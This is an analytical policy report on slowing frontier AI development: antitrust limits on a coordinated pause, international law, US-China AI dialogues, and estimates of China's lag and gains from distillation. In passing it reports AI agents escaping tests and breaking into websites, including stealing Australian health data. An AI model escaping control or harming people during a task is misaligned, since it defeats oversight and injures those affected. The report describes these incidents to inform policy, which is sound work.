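Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that it calls an experiment. The comparison is therefore loose, but he would evidently accept a wait four to six times as long if his rivals had to accept it too.

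A government can force an AI company to act quickly, as an order in June showed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Thubron reports in *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks* that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone while it worked out how to do so. But the order covered only access to one company's finished models. To set the industry's pace, a government would need to regulate training runs by every developer under its authority.

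### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies that would accept more restraint if their rivals did too could try to agree on it among themselves, but American antitrust law may prevent them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause would be an agreement to restrict output, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

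The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. The developers would resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. The table lists the four versions of the scheme with Felstead's view of the legal risk of each.

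| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | Their promises to one another | High, because a court could find it illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Mostly disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

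The features that would make a private agreement hold therefore also create the most legal risk. Firm commitments, a duty to notify the other companies, inspections and penalties for leaving would all help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed.

Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that judges might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the industry. But a company's lawyers would have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could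 sue even if federal authorities chose not to.

Holland & Knight notes that an existing statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives companies only partial protection. The firm suggests that companies involve the government early and perhaps seek new legislation.

### The proposed exemption

In his first essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

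Current and former officials doubt that companies need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

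Their answers deal with safety work in general, which is easier to defend than an agreement to slow down. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's analysis notes that the statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Two developers can probably warn each other that their models are escaping from tests, but they cannot be confident that the law lets them agree to stop training until they have fixed the problem.

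The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could use it to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead also suggested that Congress create a safe harbour for safety work, modelled on the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, but that this is the least likely one in the near term. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities needed special protection.

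### Whether a slowdown would protect the largest companies

Many people suspect the companies' motives. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to regulate in its favour. Albergotti replied that Clark and Amodei believe what they say about the danger. Even if they do, a rule can protect the companies that support it from competition.

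FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson described regulation combined with an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging" because it would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (The Blaze, 2026) argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than small ones. Some lawmakers have similar worries, according to *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, does not want the rules to come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

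How much a limit would entrench the leading companies depends on its form. A ceiling on capability stops the most advanced companies first and lets the others catch up, so it would tend to shrink the leaders' advantage. Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators are more likely to favour large companies, which have more revenue to pay for them. Lawmakers could reduce that effect by applying those duties only to developers of the most capable models. They could also answer Gomez by setting the limit themselves instead of letting the companies negotiate it.

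Parts of Amodei's proposal do not look like an attempt at regulatory capture. As quoted by Mowshowitz, he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for a single national rule and immunity from lawsuits. But he also wants tighter controls on exports to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

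Others, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, deny that a general slowdown is necessary. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax after Amodei's first essay, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. The Blaze's article cites GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in 2019 for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam. Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time. The model looks primitive today and the warnings seem exaggerated, but they were predictions of misuse, unlike the escapes of 2026, which happened.

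In September, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace their technology safely without regulation. OpenAI's own pause that month is evidence for their view. But eleven weeks after Altman made that argument, the company weakened it by describing shared standards as essential to keep cautious developers from losing ground to others. If developers agreed privately on standards for when to stop, they would face the antitrust problem again.

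## What governments have agreed and what international bodies can compel

Governments can agree with their rivals on a limit, which antitrust law may forbid companies to do, but nobody can force them to agree. International law binds a state mainly to what it has accepted. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a country that has not consented to it. If every other country joined a treaty banning a kind of AI development, the ban would not apply to a country that refused.

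Countries can also acquire duties through custom, when most of them follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. No such custom limits AI development, and if one emerged, a country that objected consistently from the start could usually stay exempt. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

### When the Security Council could impose a limit

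The main exception is the UN Security Council. Countries that join the UN agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council can impose a duty on a government that objects to that duty. In 2004 it ordered every country to outlaw help for terrorists and other private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whether or not the country had signed the treaties on those weapons.

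Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Suppose the United States and China both accepted a limit on AI, and a third country invited developers who wanted to escape it. If no other permanent member objected, the Council could order that country to stop them and all other countries to stop supplying it with chips. But either the United States or China could veto an order that enforced a limit it rejected, or one directed at a friendly country. The Council therefore could not force a limit on the two countries whose developers lead the field.

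The UN General Assembly has no veto, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations.

A government that accepts a limit still has to turn it into domestic law, because treaties normally place duties on states, not companies. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve a formal treaty. A president can reach a political understanding without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

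### What the existing arrangements require

Governments have already made several arrangements on AI. None of them sets a common point at which development has to stop.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it requires | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Nothing of developers | There is no duty to breach |
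| Council of Europe convention on AI | Countries that ratify it, in Europe or elsewhere | Measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Discussion among the parties |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China | Cooperation on understanding the risks | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at the launch, including China's Zhipu | Each company sets risk thresholds for itself and holds back a model that it cannot keep below them | Public criticism |
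| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI in the European Union, wherever they are based | For the largest models, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports | Fines, and possibly removal from the market |

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025. The panel's experts assess research on AI, much as the UN's climate panel assesses climate science, but they cannot demand a developer's records. The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, encouraged specialists from frontier AI laboratories to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The threshold experiments suggest that governments would find it easier to cooperate if the panel could narrow the disagreement over where the danger begins.

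The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it in 2024, but a country must ratify a treaty before it is bound to carry it out. Each party must consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but decides for itself. The convention also exempts national defence, activities that protect national security, and most research on systems not yet in use. A limit on training would apply mainly to that research.

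Governments commit to little when they sign the summit declarations. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that every country at the Bletchley Park summit, including the United States and China, had signed a statement on the risks of AI. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* notes that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. China missed the second day, when Britain met countries with "shared values" and several companies agreed to let governments test their models. At the Paris summit in 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration.

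The EU AI Act is the strongest of these instruments because it doesn't depend on other countries' consent. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The earlier example of a training run on 100,000 chips used 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 35 times that threshold. Any company that supplies such a model in the EU, including an American or Chinese one, has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

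For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. Losing European customers could cost it more. But a developer that does not sell its model in Europe risks neither, and the Act does not apply to AI that a government uses only for military or national security purposes. The Act would not cover a Chinese company that sold only at home, or a secret American military project. It also permits a training run of any size if the developer meets its duties under the Act.

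### What Washington and Beijing have each confirmed

The two governments' accounts of their meetings differ, so the table gives them separately.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", plus a channel for reporting incidents |
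| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control | Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions |

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on the narrowest and clearest of these points, which concerns the use of nuclear weapons. Their agreement is a political statement that provides for no inspections and sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become.

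The September agreement began with talks between the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides would set up an "incident line" and then discuss protocols to agree on the leading dangers (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). He mentioned uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the line or what each side would have to tell the other.

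The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's statement used "AI", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). This minor difference shows why one government's summary is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report on the Shenzhen meeting, said that details of the channel were still expected in the following days.

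The claim that Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen on AI's role in military decisions comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026)). Rediff (2026) reports this alongside an account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke about keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's passage on AI, as relayed by the state-run Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), does not mention weapons or record a reply from Trump. The White House had not yet published its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared.

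If Bessent is right about what the presidents told each other, they extended the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to other major military action, which would be a real step. But Washington can't accuse China of breaking the extended agreement until Beijing publicly acknowledges it. Neither the original understanding nor the extension would limit AI development, because an army could keep people in charge of its weapons while its engineers trained ever more capable models.

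### Washington's objection and Beijing's

The Trump administration opposes an international limit and sees no need for the government to slow developers down. After Amodei's first essay in September, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Veja reports that in Shenzhen he called the technology almost entirely positive but accepted that its few negative aspects needed great care. He said the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation to stifle it.

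His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accepts talks with China as long as they do not "drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. This position makes sense for a government that believes it leads in AI, because an international body would give its rivals a say over American companies, and a limit on the most advanced AI would affect the leader first.

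Bessent blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's management and said the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". That leaves out the competition that led developers to ask for common rules. He wants developers to be legally liable for what their AI agents do, which American courts could enforce without a treaty. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent damage it could afford to pay for, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it or leave no working courts.

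China asks for more international coordination than the United States does. In 2025, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules, and Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai (Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). Yet the Chinese government reacted angrily to Amodei's essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and a Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook".

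They were responding to a proposal that combined a global slowdown with continued restrictions on chip sales to China. They neither rejected nor offered a slowdown that would restrain both countries equally. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. A limit that held both countries at their current level would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would have to accept that lead in exchange for safety.

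The dispute over chips has continued alongside the talks. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI technology and supply chains. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The Commerce Department also issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

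### What the middle powers can gain

Most other countries have no frontier developer but can still be harmed by an accident at one. Australia's prime minister told the UN that OpenAI agents had broken into the website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and stolen health data. His government has an interest in how OpenAI tests its models but no direct authority over the tests.

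Finland and Norway launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, with backing from Australia and other countries. The statement calls for compulsory testing before deployment and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That meeting would take place after a threshold had been crossed, whereas a limit is meant to prevent the crossing.

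Twenty-two leaders in 20 countries supported the statement at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among those countries and that the text is not binding. The statement also does not ask for a slowdown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN, but left the choice open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved (enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report of his interview with Politico).

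These governments also want access to American technology. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates supported the Finnish-Norwegian call and signed the American supply-chain declaration less than two months later. The two positions are compatible, but a country that depends on the United States for chips and models has less freedom to press Washington for a limit.

### The British proposal

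Britain did not sign the call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He set out the idea on 30 November, the same day that OpenAI and Amodei published theirs. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* describes four guardrails:

- people control AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
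- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves science, medicine and the public, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself without human direction. He quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute believes, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

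Taken literally, the first guardrail would require governments to stop any system that people could not reliably control. That would be a limit with a required safeguard, similar to OpenAI's proposal. But Burnham has not explained who would decide whether control was good enough, or what would happen to a developer that failed. Governments could also sign the compact as a statement of principle and change nothing.

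Britain has technical expertise to offer. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the American counterpart to Britain's AI institute at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British figure. But the British institute needs American companies to share their models. mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), an Armenian translation of a September report from London, reports that the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had cleared them. It also quotes an unnamed source who said Burnham's government feared that signing formal agreements could alienate the White House.

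Burnham hopes to get the compact through the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of the largest economies, when Britain takes over the chair from the United States. Leaders would sign it in Manchester in November 2027, although he told MPs that this would be too late to agree safeguards. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, some people in the British government envisage two stages, first technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, then a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. The first stage might produce useful tests, but any company could drop out when a rival gained on it.

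### The G20 so far

In early September, G20 members moved in the other direction by backing the "Carolina Principles", American guidelines that favour light regulation and advise countries not to create new regulatory bodies for AI. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that the support was unanimous and included China and Russia. It may not have included South Africa, because Washington had said it would not invite that country's government to G20 meetings during the American presidency of the group (Martí Noticias, *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*).

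The G20 principles are not binding, so China can still promote its own organisation. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, all G20 members, joined the Finnish-Norwegian call for a new international institution a few weeks later. This does not contradict the principles if they concern only national regulators. Stan (2026) reported beforehand that the US would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

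G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. British officials expect Burnham to speak about AI there but don't expect a separate session on technology, so serious negotiation over his compact would have to wait until 2027. Trump and Xi are also expected to meet there, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

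### Why an incident channel is easier than a limit

A government can warn a rival about an accident without giving up a model, admitting inspectors or agreeing on how dangerous AI is. It may also benefit from giving the warning, whatever the rival does in return. Suppose American AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Let *q* be the chance of that mistake, *W* the damage from the retaliation and *D* what Washington loses by admitting the accident. Washington gains by giving a warning that Beijing believes when

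*q* × *W* > *D*.

If *q* is 20 per cent, *W* is 100 and *D* is 5, the warning prevents an expected loss of 20 and causes a loss of 5. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a channel could be largely self-enforcing. A limit is harder to enforce because a government may gain most by crossing it while its rival stays within it.

The channel would miss a model's escape inside a laboratory if staff caught it before it reached anyone else. In that case *q* is close to zero, so by the same inequality the government has no reason to tell its rival. It may have a strong reason not to, because the report could reveal a new capability. Yet such near misses would be some of the best evidence of how close developers were to losing control. Governments would probably have to promise to report them and accept some way of checking, which would bring back much of the difficulty of a limit.

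People who hope that the channel will lead to a limit can point to Bessent's agenda. If the two governments agreed on the leading dangers and tested models in similar ways, they would have part of what they need to define a capability threshold. Officials who had dealt with several accidents together might also trust each other more. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that both sides might build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as agricultural trade. He named AI and chip controls among the contentious subjects.

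Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that Washington wants the talks to stop well short of a limit. A working channel could even reduce the pressure for a limit, since leaders could point to it as proof that they had dealt with the danger. Washington and Moscow already wanted some kind of limit before they had the Cold War hotline, which is sometimes cited as an encouraging precedent. They had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later.

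## What happens if the leading country slows down alone

If China and the United States never agree on a limit, the United States could still slow its own developers, who have built every frontier model since 2023. The usual objection is that China would carry on and overtake them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a similar warning from Amodei's September essay, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

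This objection assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed. But they are this fast partly because they follow American companies, and they would have less to follow if those companies slowed down.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score. For each day, it counts the months since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day.

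Several estimates from 2026 use other methods. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, that compares results on published and secret test questions. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers a study of cyber tasks by Britain's AI Security Institute. In July, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) measured Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K3, on two indexes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives two later figures.

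| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Before June 2026 | The same, on public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Before June 2026 | The same, on private tests | 8 to 10 |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 |
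| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch, in Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. Developers can prepare a model for the kind of question a public test contains, and Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers do this, possibly without meaning to. Indexes also combine tests differently. Short programming jobs and tasks for AI agents make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at those. Epoch's index adjusts more for the difficulty of each test. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old American model.

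Some claims that China has caught up are based on the gap in test scores instead of the gap in time. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only 3 per cent behind, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A DeepSeek model had scored 81.1 on one leaderboard, and Anthropic's best model had scored 83.4. But two points near the top of a test may represent a few weeks of progress or many months. Scores can also change quickly. By late November, after new American releases and a change in method, the best American model led the Artificial Analysis index by 65 to 47.

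Epoch counts from the date of public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

All of these figures measure how long ago the United States reached China's current level. How long a limit would last depends on when China would reach the current American level. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This is longer than the backward-looking gap because the American trend is steeper.

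Epoch finds that open models trail closed ones by about as much as Chinese models trail American ones. This is because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. The Chinese lag is therefore also a rough guide to how soon a developer anywhere will be able to download a model as capable as the leaders' models are today.

### How a follower gains from a leader

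A follower first learns from the leader that something can be done, so it knows the effort will not be wasted. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several other developers built their own within months, some with much less computation, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The follower then picks up methods from research papers, blog posts, gossip and people who change jobs. If the leader finds a way to train the same model with fewer chips, the follower can use it without repeating the failed experiments. This saves only part of the cost. Epoch notes that Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, still use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

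Training materials also get cheaper for developers who wait. Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and for simulated tasks that models practise on by trial and error. Suppliers often sell the same materials to others months later for far less. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* therefore argues that "months behind" may mean later access to these materials rather than weaker research.

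Distillation lets the follower copy skills from the leader's finished model by training on its answers. The leader had to develop those skills through reinforcement learning, which now takes more than half of American developers' computation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

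In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect data from its models through about 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies in five months. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has gained a skill this way, others can distil it from that developer's model.

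Finally, a follower can steal the leader's parameters. It then has the model without training anything, although it still needs chips to run it. A follower can even steal models that the leader has never released, whereas distilling a model requires some access to it.

### How much following is worth

ChinaTalk's analysis, published in December 2026, estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow them. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relationship between computing power and capability. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks following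 as a whole shortens it slightly more, because distillation is only one part of following.

The result matches the observed gap, but that does not prove that following explains the missing six months. Chinese developers might instead be using their chips more efficiently. This is the most important uncertainty in the argument, because an American slowdown would take away what they gain by following but not their own efficiency.

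ChinaTalk doubts the efficiency explanation, citing Epoch's argument that developers with less computing power can run fewer experiments, so there is no obvious reason they would find better methods faster. But Epoch is more cautious than IFP in estimating the effect of distillation. It guesses that distillation makes a ten-fold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but does not eliminate it, and it calls the evidence patchy. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to ChinaTalk's view.

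Others think distillation matters much less. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that its effect is oversold and that it is not the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the likely effect of the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed as "very mixed". Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

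New defences could test IFP's claim. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and screens for suspicious requests, and says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If IFP is right, Chinese progress should soon slow noticeably. There are some signs of this, since Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release. But a source quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) links further delay to new American restrictions on renting chips abroad. Because both measures started in the same autumn, it will be hard to tell which one caused a slowdown.

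The defences may not last either. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign computers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. In programming, a follower can also learn from the code a model writes and the steps it takes, even if its reasoning is hidden.

### Slowing down by restricting inputs

The AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought had already described how the United States might pace AI development. ChinaTalk combines their work with IFP's estimate to examine how Chinese developers would respond in two scenarios. In the first, the US government restricts what American developers can use, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research.

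ChinaTalk expects that slowing down alone would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more computation, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips loses less of its lead than one might expect. On IFP's figures, if a 16-fold advantage in computation (four doublings) is worth 13 months and each doubling counts equally, one doubling is worth 3.25 months.

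If American developers gave up half their computation, their lead from computation would therefore fall from 13 months to 9.75. If China still regained 6.5 months by following, the remaining lead would be just over three months. Giving up three quarters would reduce the lead from computation to 6.5 months, and following could cancel all of it. That last estimate is too pessimistic, since a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. Even so, the figures support ChinaTalk's conclusion better for a moderate cut than for a severe one.

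If the United States instead capped its computation at a fixed level, Chinese computing power would keep growing until it reached that level, and the American advantage would disappear.

The effect of restricting automated research is harder to estimate. Epoch expects companies with the most chips to gain increasingly from using their best models to speed up their own work, which could widen the gap with China. If the leading country banned this, it would give up a growing advantage but also address the danger that Amodei put first in his September essay.

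### Slowing down by delaying releases

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American developers keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose they used to release models as soon as they finished them, the best Chinese model was seven months behind, and China gains six months by following American developers. Suppose they then begin to hold each model back for six months.

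If Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would still be seven months behind the newest internal models but only one month behind the public ones, which would now be six months old. But they would also have older models to learn from. If they lost the full six months they had gained by following, they would fall to 13 months behind the internal models and again be seven months behind the public ones.

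| | Behind American public models | Behind American internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 7 months | 7 months |
| Delay, China loses nothing | 1 month | 7 months |
| Delay, China loses three months | 4 months | 10 months |
| Delay, China loses six months | 7 months | 13 months |

In every row, the American lead in internal models stays the same or grows, which is why ChinaTalk argues that release delays would probably preserve that lead and might widen it. If American developers were already waiting two months to release models before the change, each figure in the last column would be two months higher.

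The delay would take time to hurt China. When it began, the best public American model would still be seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, so Chinese developers would have plenty left to copy. The gap between the two countries' public models would shrink first, and people in Washington might conclude that the policy was failing. Something similar may have happened in July, when scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models.

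Customers would see the public gap too, and some might switch to Chinese models. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but does not expect all of it to go to Chinese companies.

A release delay also does little to enforce a limit on development. ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing, because capabilities grow just as fast inside the companies. And the longer a company withholds a valuable model, the more reason a rival has to steal it.

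### How long the lead would last

Suppose the United States has a lead of *L* months, cuts its pace to a fraction *f* of normal, and China's pace falls to a fraction *g*. If *g* is larger than *f*, China draws level after

*L*/(*g* − *f*) months.

With a lead of seven months, the results are:

| China's pace | United States at half pace | United States stopped |
|---|---|---|
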